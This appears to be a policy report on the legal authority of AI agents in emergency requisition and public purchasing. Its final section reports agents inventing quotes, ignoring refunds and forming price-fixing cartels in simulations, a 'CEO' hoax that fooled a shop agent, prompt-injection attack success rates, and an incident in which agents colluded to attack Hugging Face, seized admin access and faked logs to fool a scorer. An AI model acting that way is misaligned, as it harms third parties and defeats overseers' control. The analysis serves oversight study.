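*Pintarich* was about a badly used template, and the software made no judgments. But the majority's reasoning would cause problems for a flood agent that acts while the duty officer is asleep. The removals company could argue that nobody decided to take its trucks, so the city held them unlawfully. The city could use the same reasoning to disown a rental rate that the agent had promised. A rule that lets a government choose afterwards whether its software's messages bind it is bad for emergencies,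 when suppliers have to act on a message at once.

Legislation can fix this, as in Australia, where social security law treats the output of an approved computer program as the decision of the responsible official. A decision attributed to an official in this way can still be unlawful. In 2023 a royal commission into Robodebt, a scheme that had used automated calculations to raise unlawful debts against welfare recipients, recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on one in November 2024.

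#### The British minister and the food factory

Britain's main rule on delegation comes from a requisition case. During the Second World War, a senior official at the Commissioners of Works handled the requisition of a food factory owned by a company called Carltona. The company complained that the minister in charge had never considered the matter personally. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the Court of Appeal held that ministers have far too many duties to perform them all in person, so an official's decision counts as the minister's own, and the minister answers for it to Parliament.

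Under the *Carltona* principle, then, no delegation technically takes place. The principle may not cover software, even though a minister could answer for a program as well as for a clerk whom the minister has never met. The court assumed that the work would go to responsible officials, and that a minister who gave an important matter to someone too junior would have to explain this to Parliament. A program has no comparable rank or experience. Parliament also thought it necessary to state in the Social Security Act 1998 that a computer may make certain decisions if an officer is responsible for operating it. This suggests that *Carltona* doesn't apply to computers, though Parliament may just have been cautious.

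Some powers are too serious for a minister to delegate even to officials. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that a minister had to consider personally whether to detain someone without trial. Seizing trucks is less serious than detention, but if an emergency statute named a senior minister, a court could read it the same way. *Carltona* would also be little use to an English river city, because councils delegate under a different law, which allows them to pass functions to committees, officers and other councils.

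### European rules

European law regulates automated decisions more directly. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A government can still pass a law authorising such decisions if the law protects the people affected. The right belongs to individuals, so a removals company couldn't invoke it, though a man who owned trucks in his own name might.

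In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The same reasoning would apply to a flood agent that only gave a site a danger score, if the duty officer nearly always followed it. European law is stricter on this point than the US Supreme Court was about the FCC's private adviser.

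Since 2017, Germany's general law on administrative procedure has let authorities issue a fully automated decision only if legislation permits it and the authority has no discretion or margin of judgment. A fixed fee would qualify, but most requisitions wouldn't, because someone has to judge whether the emergency is serious enough and whose property to take.

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to dispatch emergency first-response services or set priorities among them. Providers and users of such systems will have duties on risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. An agent that sent fire crews with pumps would count as high-risk, while one that only hired pumps from a private firm might not. The Act doesn't authorize any system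 to requisition anything, so a city that complied with it would still need a separate legal basis for taking trucks.

### The case that existing law is enough

*Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017) makes the best-known argument that machine decisions can fit existing American legal doctrine. A learning algorithm needs a mathematically stated goal, so an official who uses one has to be more precise than Congress usually is. The traditional fear about delegating to private parties is that they will favour their own business interests, which an algorithm does not have. Officials still choose the goal, the data and whether to use the system. For hearings about individual rights, American courts weigh a procedure's accuracy, its cost and the interests at stake, and an accurate algorithm could do well on that test.

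Coglianese (2021) later went further in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, arguing that responsible use of machine learning might serve expert decision-making and democratic accountability better than the present system. Coglianese and Lai, in *Assessing Automated Administration*, add that human officials are a poor standard of comparison, because their biases and the failures of group decision-making have sometimes led to tragedies.

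The argument about precise goals was stronger in 2017 than it is now. It suits a model trained to predict water depth, whose goal is to minimize prediction error. But today's AI agents usually take instructions in ordinary language. If the council tells one to protect critical sites without imposing unreasonable burdens on business, the agent has to decide what "critical" and "unreasonable" mean, just as an official would. Replacing those words with numbers, such as the value of an hour's delay to a builder, would be a policy choice that the council should make, not a software engineer.

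Delegating the power to an AI system also makes it difficult to give reasons for decisions. Bell (2021) argues that AI's opacity and its reliance on unintuitive correlations threaten three norms of administrative law: that officials judge people individually by announced criteria, that rules are a rational means to an end, and that outsiders can review decisions. If the removals company asks why the agent took its trucks and not a rival's, a language model will readily write an explanation, but that explanation may not match what produced the choice. American courts expect an agency to give its true reasons, not plausible ones it made up afterwards.

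Supporters of automation could reply that the city can justify the system as a whole by publishing its goal and its test error rate. This would defend the council's decision to buy the system quite well, but the removals company would learn little about its own trucks. Officials can't always give their true reasons either, but a complainant can question them under oath and compare their answers with their emails.

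The strongest objection is that an official can accept blame in advance for everything an agent does and still be unable to explain any particular claim. Coglianese and Lehr partly accept this, since they want governments to preserve ways for officials to engage empathically with the public. Coglianese and Lai also say that legality depends on responsible choices about when and how to automate. This work shows convincingly that American law has no general ban on machine decisions, but it gives much weaker support for the idea that a machine could lawfully decide, by itself, that an emergency justifies taking someone's property.

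### Two versions of the flood agent

Suppose the council adopts a fixed rule: if the mayor has declared an emergency and the river gauge passes four metres, the software orders twelve pumps from the hire firm at its listed price. In the other version, the council tells an AI model to protect critical sites and lets it judge whether the substation is in danger, how many pumps it needs and whose to claim. Assume that the city has the legal power to place compulsory orders in both cases. The likely results are:

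| Legal question | Fixed rule | Model that judges need |
|---|---|---|
| Subdelegation in the US | Probably lawful, since the council made the choice | Probably needs explicit legislation or an official's approval |
| Signature on a US rated order | Arguable, if an officer signed the standing instruction | Weak, since the officer would certify a judgment that nobody had reviewed |
| Existence of a decision in Australia | Arguable, since people reached the conclusion in advance | Doubtful, unless a statute treats the output as an official's decision |
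| Default rule in Germany | Lawful if legislation permits automation and leaves no discretion | Unlawful, because the model exercises judgment |

The fixed rule is easier to defend in court but much worse at dealing with floods. It would order twelve pumps even if the utility had already surrounded the substation with sandbags. If the order were rated, that could break the ban on claiming more than the buyer needs. British courts also object when an official with discretion follows a policy so rigidly that no exceptional case could change the result. The council would therefore need someone on duty who could depart from the rule.

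A rule can also look more fixed than it is. Suppose a forecast replaces the gauge, and the software orders pumps whenever the model finds a 70% chance of water entering the substation. The council still chose the threshold, but the model's forecast now largely determines whether pumps are ordered, much as the credit score largely determined the outcome in *SCHUFA*. The agent in the flood city works this way, so the city's lawyers shouldn't rely too much on the fixed-rule column.

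Under present law, when a claim depends on a judgment about need, the safest arrangement is for the model to recommend the claim and an authorised officer to approve it before it takes effect. A legislature that wanted more speed could pass a law that treats the model's output as the city's decision, names the official responsible for it, and limits the kinds of property the model may claim. This would address the problem raised by *Pintarich* and most of the objections to subdelegation, though owners could still challenge particular claims.

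### What should stay with people

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs*, draws on administrative law to suggest which decisions humans should keep. The paper is about using AI to govern AI, so it applies to requisition only by analogy. Caputo compares an AI system to an expert agency that knows more than the legislature overseeing it and may not share the legislature's goals. Courts oversee such agencies partly by reviewing their procedures, because a judge who can't tell whether a technical decision was correct can still check that the agency gave reasons and considered the evidence. Caputo would require AI systems to do both, and to consider public comments.

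The paper suggests that AI could do much of the technical work of setting the thresholds at which companies test their models for serious risks, though an accountable human might still need to accept or reject the result. It also suggests that AI could distribute a company's safety-testing resources, with human sign-off on "huge shifts". For matters of life and death, such as military use of autonomous AI, it suggests that people should design the rules themselves or closely instruct and oversee any AI that designs them.

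In the flood city, this would let the agent propose the river level that activates its powers, but the council would set that level after hearing from the hire firms and hauliers whose property was at risk. The agent could move small computing jobs by itself but would need a signature before clearing the whole cluster. Caputo also expects that governments or AI companies may need rules for distributing computing power, perhaps including rights that users could enforce. These would help the planners who lost their simulation.

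Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and doesn't say how big a shift has to be before a human must approve it. The answer would depend on whose resources the city counted, because three trucks are a minor item in a city's flood response but could be most of a small removals company's fleet.

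## What authority do AI systems hold in emergencies and public purchasing today?

No public record shows an AI system holding the flood agent's full power to judge that there is an emergency, decide what is needed and take it ahead of other people without asking anyone. Several deployed systems hold parts of that power. Software at the US Defense Logistics Agency awards contracts without a human buyer, and some of the agency's orders carry priority ratings, but the software follows fixed rules and doesn't judge need. An AI system in New Orleans answers some emergency calls but can't send an ambulance. Albania's AI minister, the most famous case, doesn't appear to make any decisions.

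### Contracts with no buyer

The Defense Logistics Agency buys supplies for the US military. The Defense Logistics Agency's *Master Solicitation for Automated Simplified Acquisitions* (2026) sets the standing terms for its smaller purchases, up to a limit that is now $350,000 for most federal buying. A program handles many of these purchases, some with a buyer's help and some entirely by itself:

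1. The agency posts a request for quotations on its online bid board.
2. Suppliers submit their prices, normally by 3 p.m. on the closing date.
3. The program sets aside any quotation that departs from the request on matters such as quantity, packaging or inspection, and tests whether the price is reasonable.
4. It picks the cheapest of the rest. If two tie, it prefers domestic goods, then small businesses, then faster delivery, then whoever quoted first.
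5. It posts the award and emails the order to the supplier.

This program would be poorly suited to buying supplies in a flood. It chooses on price alone unless there is a tie, and a supplier can qualify even if it quotes a later delivery date than the agency asked for. If one firm offered twelve pumps for $60,000 in two days and another offered them for $58,000 in thirty, the program would choose the second offer. A contracting officer evaluating the same quotations by hand would have to consider delivery. The program would also be slow for a flood, since evaluation normally starts three business days after the request goes out, even for the smallest purchases. The agency can make an award sooner if it has documented the urgency.

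Priority ratings bring the Defense Logistics Agency's automated purchasing closer to the flood agent. The agency tells suppliers that some of its purchase orders are rated under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, but not how many of those come from fully automated awards. If any do, software is already placing orders that delay other customers' orders. The winning supplier agreed to this by bidding, but its other customers did not, nor did the companies further down the supply chain that have to accept its rated orders for parts.

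A person or another system decides what the military needs before the program starts, and the program only chooses the supplier. In that respect it resembles the fixed-rule version of the flood agent. The purchases are also reasonably well documented, since the Defense Logistics Agency's *Part 13* requires contracting officers to record the basis for every award of this kind. Contracting officers also take over purchases that the program can't complete, but it is unclear which official could halt the program.

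To guard against abuse, the program also excludes firms that registered in the past sixty days if they submit far more quotations than new firms usually do. A city that let an agent place orders would want a similar check on the agent, since software can send requests as easily as bids.

### Software that reviews bids

AI systems that read and score proposals have less authority than the Defense Logistics Agency's program, although the technology is more advanced. Roe and Turnipseed (2026) write in *Keeping Humans in Command* that federal purchasing offices are testing or already using AI tools for market research, drafting requirements, checking prices and evaluating proposals. Roe works at MITRE, a non-profit that advises the government, and Turnipseed works at the Department of Veterans Affairs, so they have inside knowledge of this work, but they describe the trials in general terms and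 give no error rates.

Under federal rules, choosing the contract winner is an inherently governmental function. Roe and Turnipseed add that recent bid protest rulings require the official who chooses to make an independent assessment, not just adopt the evaluators' work. Formally, then, an AI reviewer only advises. Roe and Turnipseed worry that officials short of time will defer to its scores, and that contractors will use AI to write proposals for the government's AI to read.

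A simple program can award a contract but a sophisticated model can't, probably because the program only compares prices, whereas scoring "technical merit" takes judgment.

Other countries also use AI mostly in the early stages of purchasing. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026) cites figures from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) on the AI models in a 2025 survey of public procurement. Of these models, 54% supported planning before a tender, 31% the tender itself, and 4% operational work. Brazil's audit office, for example, uses a system called Alice to look for fraud. Such a system can prompt an official to stop a purchase, but it doesn't make purchases itself.

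### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister and promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible". Diella had started as an assistant on the government's online services portal.

The decree gave Diella much less authority than the announcement suggested. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the president's list of the new cabinet didn't include Diella. Article 2 of the decree instead made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". The constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, so Diella could hardly have joined the cabinet in the ordinary way. The opposition objected to Rama's direct responsibility, according to the Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama's new cabinet and virtual minister*.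 For accountability, that responsibility is probably the best part of the arrangement, because a named person has to answer for the system.

A month after the appointment, DW found no evidence that Diella had a real decision-making role. Besmir Semanaj, an Albanian IT specialist, called it "just a chatbot". The government had published nothing about its training data, its code or who supervised it, so outsiders could not check its role. There is no sign that Diella can commit public money without human involvement.

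The main events since then have also had little to do with tenders. Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the government used for Diella, sued the government, its IT agency, the company that helped produce the avatar, and Rama. DW reported that she wants €1 million in damages and has asked the court to suspend the use of her image in the meantime, and that a hearing was set for February 2026. The government also plans 83 AI assistants for members of parliament by the end of 2026, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. They would transcribe sessions and suggest replies in debates.

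If Diella ever judges tenders, its training data will matter more than its title. Brojka points out that a model trained on past awards could learn to favour the companies that won them corruptly, and that its apparent neutrality would make the results look legitimate. This is a serious risk in Albania, where by Brojka's count prosecutors have charged thirty former senior officials in corruption cases.

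### Repeat crash calls in New Orleans

New Orleans has one of the best-documented AI systems in emergency services, partly because the agency that runs the city's 911 line published a detailed correction to news coverage of it. In August 2026, the Shreveport Times' *New Orleans using AI to answer 911 calls instead of human dispatchers* (2026) had described the system as a new tool still in testing, and national outlets had repeated the story.

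According to the Orleans Parish Communication District's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026), the AI answers 911 calls only when every operator is busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash that 911 already knows about. It asks callers whether they are reporting that crash. Any answer except "yes", in any language, sends the caller back to the queue for a human. The AI tells callers who say yes that responders know about the crash, and that they should stay on the line if they were involved or have more information, but may otherwise hang up.

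The district told Fox News that the system can't dispatch responders, rank a call's urgency or end a call. It doesn't requisition anything, but it helps allocate operators' time, which is scarce. Someone calling about a heart attack, for example, reaches an operator before a driver reporting a known crash. The system makes these decisions without a person approving each one, and leaves a record for later review.

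New Orleans 911 most likely began using its AI triage tool in autumn 2023, though sources differ. The agency announced in Orleans Parish Communication District (2023) that it would deploy the tool in the last quarter of that year, and its 2026 correction gives fall 2023. That August, the district's director, Karl Fasold, said the tool had been in use for "the past two years" (Fasold, in *OPCD responds to article on use of AI*), which looks like a loose estimate. *New Orleans 911 is triaging emergency calls with AI* (Wood, 2024) still described it as a test in July 2024, which may have started the later confusion.

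#### How many calls, and how many mistakes

The district and Carbyne, the company that makes the AI, give different figures for how much work it does. The district says the AI handles 15 to 18 of every 20 calls about a crash, according to IBTimes UK's *New Orleans Confirms AI Is Now Answering Certain 911 Calls*. Carbyne expects six in 20, according to its *How New Orleans 911 Achieved a 30% Reduction in Redundant Calls*, although a vendor has an incentive to give the higher number. The figures could both be true if the district was describing a bad rush hour, since the AI answers only when all the operators are busy. Nobody has published the call data that would resolve the difference.

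The AI handles a small share of all emergency calls. Fasold said in Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls* that callers reach a human 90% of the time. Carbyne counted about 3,500 "events" in ninety days, or roughly 39 a day, at a centre that takes more than a thousand emergency calls daily.

The district reviewed every call the AI handled in its first three months and told Fox News that it found no false positives or false negatives, but no outside body has published an audit. A spokesperson told IBTimes UK that "100 percent were processed properly", without saying what counted as proper.

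Even if the AI handled 3,500 calls in three months without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 3,500 (the usual 95% upper limit when a test finds no errors, assuming they occur at random). At 39 calls a day, that would be about one mistake a month. This rate is good for a phone system, but one mishandled call could be fatal. Fasold made much the same point in Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026), explaining why the district would use AI freely on its non-emergency line but not on 911.

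A circle with a 200-metre radius covers more than twelve hectares, so it could easily contain two crashes. Someone who sees the second crash might assume the AI's question is about that one, say yes and hang up. Audacy quotes Fasold as saying that such calls don't count as abandoned, so operators don't have to ring the callers back. Nobody would have a reason to play the recording of the call.

The most troubling incident came on 1 January 2025, when a man drove a truck into a crowd on Bourbon Street and killed fourteen people. The AI answered the first two 911 calls before passing them to a human, and for about twenty seconds the attack was recorded as a hit-and-run crash, Fasold said in GovTech's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI*. An error that brief probably made little difference. The district's spokesperson has since told IBTimes UK that a human will always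 be the first voice callers hear when reporting violent crimes and life-threatening emergencies, although this was not the case for the first two Bourbon Street calls. The software can't identify such calls before answering them.

The incident is also hard to reconcile with the 200-metre rule, under which the AI should have answered only if 911 already knew of a crash nearby. Fasold's account doesn't identify that crash. The flood agent could make a similar error if it treated a burst water main as part of the flood it was already tracking.

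Callers can get past the AI by giving any answer other than yes, but GovTech reports that nobody explicitly tells them they are talking to an AI. The district can presumably turn the system off, though it hasn't said which official could do so during a night shift.

### Incident reports and green lights

The US Energy Department's system has less authority than its publicity implies. The department uses Dataminr software to report incidents near its sites, including those of the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department offloads some emergency operations to AI* (2026), the department first deployed the software in January 2025 and says it would otherwise need a large team to do this work. Nothing in that description lets the software order supplies or send crews.

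Bad advice can still do harm, and outsiders can't tell how the department guards against it. FedScoop found nothing about risk mitigation in the department's public inventory of its AI uses, and the department didn't respond to FedScoop's questions. Dia Adams, chair of the think tank The AI Table, recommended audit trails and tests under rare conditions. These would be a sensible minimum for the flood city too, since a flood forecaster is most likely to fail in conditions that are rare in its data.

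Ambulances in many cities have had a stronger power for decades. A transmitter or GPS unit in the vehicle sends a priority request to the traffic signal, which cuts short the green light on the cross street. Other drivers have to stop and can't object, and nobody compensates them, though they lose very little. The signal grants priority in seconds without an official's approval, but people have already made the hard decisions to send the ambulance and switch on its lights. Signal equipment commonly logs each request, and the city's traffic staff can disable the function.

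Chinese "city brain" systems extend this from one junction to a whole route. The first, which Alibaba began building in Hangzhou in 2016, combines traffic data from across the city and can clear a series of lights ahead of an ambulance. Alibaba has said that this roughly halved ambulance journey times in one district, but the figure is not an independent measurement. Clearing a route also delays more people than clearing a junction, and when two ambulances are on crossing routes, the system has to give one priority.

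None of these systems announces a planned action and then waits for objections, although designers of AI agents often propose this.

| System | Degree of machine authority | Record kept | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Logistics Agency awards | Acts and reports afterwards; prepares the award when a buyer assists | Posted award and purchase file | Unclear for the program as a whole |
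| AI review of federal bids | Advises | Varies by agency | The official who chooses the winner can disregard it |
| Diella | Advises, at most | None published | Rama is responsible for it |
| New Orleans crash calls | Acts and reports afterwards, on one type of call | Call data and audio | The caller, for that call; the district, for the system |
| Energy Department incident reports | Advises | Unclear | Unclear |
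| Ambulance signal priority | Acts and reports afterwards | Usually a log in the signal equipment | City traffic staff |
| Hangzhou's city brain | Acts and reports afterwards, by Alibaba's account | Unclear | Unclear |

The AI systems that act alone make small or reversible claims on resources, or choose among sellers who volunteered. Most of the evidence on how AI agents behave with more freedom in handling money comes from experiments.

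### What agencies learn when they buy AI

A city that wanted a flood agent would probably buy one, and federal agencies have had mixed experiences buying AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government. None of the 13 systems makes purchases itself. They include chatbots, face-matching software for airports and a tool that identifies possible military targets for people to assess. GAO chose the sample for variety, so its findings may not hold for every agency.

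One of the two FEMA systems used aerial images to assess building damage after disasters. Staff found that it struggled to tell different types of dwelling apart, and they expected more errors in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but didn't document the problem for colleagues. FEMA also hadn't secured the right to share the results with its state partners, so a state flood office could have been waiting for a damage map that FEMA already had.

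The other system helped write plans for reducing disaster risks. FEMA bought it through an existing contract to meet a deadline, so it couldn't require the vendor to keep testing the system after the award. By February 2026 FEMA had retired both systems. The flood city could easily give up ongoing testing for the same reason if it bought its agent a month before the rainy season.

Officials across the agencies reported difficulty finding experts, protecting data and intellectual property, dealing with slow purchasing procedures, defining requirements, testing, and working out the cost. GAO found that none of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from these purchases, because their policies didn't require it. All four agreed to change this.

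Agencies also sometimes get AI they didn't ask for. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor included a chatbot that wasn't in the requirements. A chatbot is fairly harmless, but a vendor could add an ordering function to a city's logistics software in the same way, giving an AI agent the power to make purchases when the council had never discussed it.

### City and state rules

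*Beyond Generation* (2026), by the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO), reports that 88% of US states have responsible-use policies, flexible guardrails, security policies or ethics requirements for AI, and 84% keep an inventory of their AI uses. The 88% figure combines strict rules with loose ones, so it doesn't show how many states could stop an agency from giving an AI agent the power to spend money.

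The newest guidance, the Urban Institute's *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (2026), deals directly with AI agents. The Washington think tank published it for state and local governments in August, and the trade press reported on it the next month (Levinson 2026, *Urban Institute releases guidance for state and local agentic AI adoption*). The playbook covers oversight, security, transparency and accountability, and is meant to help agencies decide where people still need to review an agent's actions. State and local governments are not required to follow it.

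Some cities have binding rules, but these tend to require disclosure rather than limit power. New York City's Local Law 35 of 2022 requires city agencies to report each year on the algorithmic tools they use in decisions that materially affect the public, including each tool's purpose and vendor. If New York ran the flood agent, the removals company could learn from that report that the agent existed. But the law wouldn't cap the number of trucks the agent could claim, and the report might appear months after the flood.

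New Orleans has put AI on its 911 line, but Fasold and two computer scientists at Tulane University, Aron Culotta and Nick Mattei, knew of no city policy on AI in emergency response, according to GovTech. The district set the 200-metre rule itself, so it could presumably widen the radius or add house fires without a city council vote.

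## How do AI agents behave when they control money or computing resources?

AI agents now handle routine buying fairly well, but they are much less dependable when someone lies to them or when they can't finish a task by permitted means, and both situations are likely in a flood. The evidence comes from shops, simulations and security tests rather than real emergencies, so it shows how the flood agent might fail but not how often.

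### Agents that run shops

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, lost money at first, partly because staff goaded it into selling tungsten cubes below cost. By December Claudius had largely stopped having loss-making weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). By then it could reliably find goods, set profitable prices and complete sales.

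Newer models were only part of the reason. Claudius also got a customer database, better web search and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. One of the most effective changes was a rule that it check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which made its quotes higher and slower but more realistic. A similar rule would add a few minutes to each of the flood city's orders, but it might reveal that the hire firm's pumps were on the wrong side of the river.

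Claudius couldn't pay for anything itself, because Anthropic wanted it to check with a person before every purchase. In this it resembled a flood agent that prepares orders for a person to sign, so its record is only weak evidence of how an agent would behave if it could order pumps while the duty officer is asleep. Claudius also misjudged its powers. When a staff member reported shoplifting, it began negotiating to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It backed off when a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to employ anyone.

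Andon Labs gave its agents more freedom in 2026. An agent called Luna received $100,000 and a three-year lease to run a shop in San Francisco. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna hired staff but made scheduling mistakes and placed large unnecessary orders. Another agent, Mona, ran a café in Stockholm. According to Andon Labs, quoted in Willison's (2026) *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. On some days Mona forgot to order bread, so the café had no sandwiches to sell. PC Gamer's *Google AI bot put in charge of Swedish coffee shop* reports that the café had taken in $5,700 since opening in mid-April, on a starting budget of more than $21,000.

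Surplus tomatoes cost the café's owner money and do little harm to anyone else, but every surplus pump bought under a priority order would be taken from another customer.

Mona's way of correcting its mistakes is more worrying for the flood city. It often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel an order because of its own error. An agent with real priority rights might also use them to fix its own mistakes, and suppliers would have to respond. Willison thinks it is unethical to run such experiments on people who haven't agreed to take part, and wants a person to check any outgoing action that affects others.

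### Profit at other people's expense

Simulations let researchers repeat a test many times. In Vending-Bench, also by Andon Labs, an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version adds adversarial suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. A model's score is the money it has at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

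In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 set a record with an average of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). That is far less than the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could make in Vending-Bench 2, though the comparison is rough because TechRepublic describes the record as coming from a contest between rival operators.

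Opus 5 made some of its money dishonestly. It invented competing quotes when bargaining with suppliers and broke 11 truces with rival agents, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi, a Chinese model, broke one. Over six runs, Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds, and in one run it reasoned that ignoring their emails carried no clear penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won the contest, so a model could treat customers better without losing.

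The agents were told only to make more money than the others, and every report they sent to management got the same automatic reply and led to no action. A flood agent told only to keep water out of a substation would have a similar gap in its goals, because they wouldn't include avoiding delays for the builder. GPT-5.6 Sol's refunds suggest that some models would partly fill that gap without being told to. A city shouldn't rely on that, though, since it can instruct the agent to consider the builder.

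Newer models don't always behave better. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 for the earlier Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also went back to deceptive bargaining, which Opus 4.8 had largely abandoned. If a vendor updates the flood agent's model every few weeks, the city will need to repeat its tests after each update.

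Agents can also choose badly among honest sellers. In 2025 Microsoft researchers built Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which AI customers deal with AI businesses. The customers strongly favoured the first offer they received, so a quick reply helped a seller 10 to 30 times as much as a better offer. The models tested are now old, and a quick reply does have some value in a flood, but the hire firm that answers first may have the wrong pumps.

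### Lies and planted instructions

Claudius was easy to fool about who was in charge. Anthropic had given it another AI agent as a manager and held a vote on the manager's name. One staff member claimed their whole part of the company had voted for a particular name, and Claudius accepted this without evidence. It then confused naming the manager with choosing one, and announced that an employee called Mihir was the new chief executive. The people running the experiment had to take back control.

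The staff were joking, but someone could try much the same trick on the flood agent by falsely telling it that the mayor had declared an emergency. Anthropic later let reporters at The Wall Street Journal try to fool the AI shopkeeper. Futurism reports that it started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

Magentic Marketplace included a test of how AI agents respond to false authority and false urgency when making purchases. Some businesses claimed credentials they didn't have, while others hid instructions in their messages and used emergency language. None of these tactics changed Claude Sonnet 4's purchases, but GPT-4o followed the hidden instructions and sent every payment to the dishonest sellers. Both models date from 2025 or earlier, and they were only ordering things like restaurant meals.

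Later tests of planted instructions, which attackers hide in the documents or web pages that an agent reads, show a similar spread. In a public contest that Gray Swan (2025), an AI safety company, ran with the UK's AI Security Institute, people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to do something harmful, and about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. In December 2026 the company published new results on how often attackers compromised each model within 15 attempts. The rate was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the best performer, and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the worst, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 64.7%.

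Even a 2.3% chance of success in 15 attempts is worrying for an agent that can take people's property, because an attacker can keep trying. If every batch of 15 had the same independent chance of success, the attacker would have a 37% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attack that failed once may well fail again, but attackers also learn. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warned that their methods are becoming more sophisticated.

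These rates don't cover lies about facts. A caller's false report that a levee has failed contains no instruction, so an agent that ignores every planted instruction could still order twelve pumps because of it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious case of agents exceeding their authority involved computers rather than money. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a practice program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all downloaded software from the same internal store, whose design didn't keep users' activity separate. Agents with impossible tasks noticed traces of other agents there and began leaving messages.

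*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, conducted the investigation with help from Redwood Research, another research group.

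Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had found a way to work out every flag. But they believed that the scorer would check how each agent had obtained its flag, a check OpenAI had never implemented, and they hoped to find clues about the scorer on Hugging Face's servers.

METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their tasks, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part, though some may have done so only briefly.

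The agents also created a chain of command that nobody had authorised. One of them gave out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that came from this coordinator. Some agents, persuaded by others that the group would benefit, ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks. A city that traced an unauthorised claim through a chain like this might find that it started with another agent and that no official had approved it.

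#### What it implies for shared computers

In the flood city's cluster, as in OpenAI's test, many users work separately on shared equipment. Agents could leave messages in OpenAI's software store with only the permission they needed to install software, and by the end of the period METR studied, they had also obtained administrator access to the store. A city that looked only at which jobs each agent may stop could miss such a channel, and the planning department's agent and the flood agent could then coordinate without either department knowing.

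Some agents have used computing capacity that belonged to someone else. METR describes agents that could run code on a machine rented by a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, because the customer's security had failed. They used the machine mainly for easier access to the internet. In a technical report, Alibaba researchers described a more direct diversion, in which ROME, an agent they were training, used some of the processors allotted to its training to mine cryptocurrency. Neither case involved an agent claiming emergency priority, but both show that agents may use computing capacity without permission if they can reach it.

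Agents also tampered with their own records. METR found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, where an agent had appeared to run one command while running another. The fakes it found were small tests, intended to fool the automated scorer rather than people. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 incidents that combine overreach and deception, but in none of them did the agent effectively disable a monitor or erase the evidence. Monitoring still works only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI didn't know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

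#### How far the case applies to a city

ExploitGym was almost designed to produce this behaviour. Its agents were assigned to hack, and LessWrong commenters discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* noted an estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs couldn't be broken in the intended way. The main model was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. No city would buy that model for flood response or ask its agent to break into things.

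But a flood can also make an agent's task impossible. If no permitted order can save the substation, an agent that has learned to finish its task by any means has a reason to look for an order that isn't permitted. The incident is good evidence that agents can do this together and at scale, but it doesn't show how likely a city's own agent is to try.

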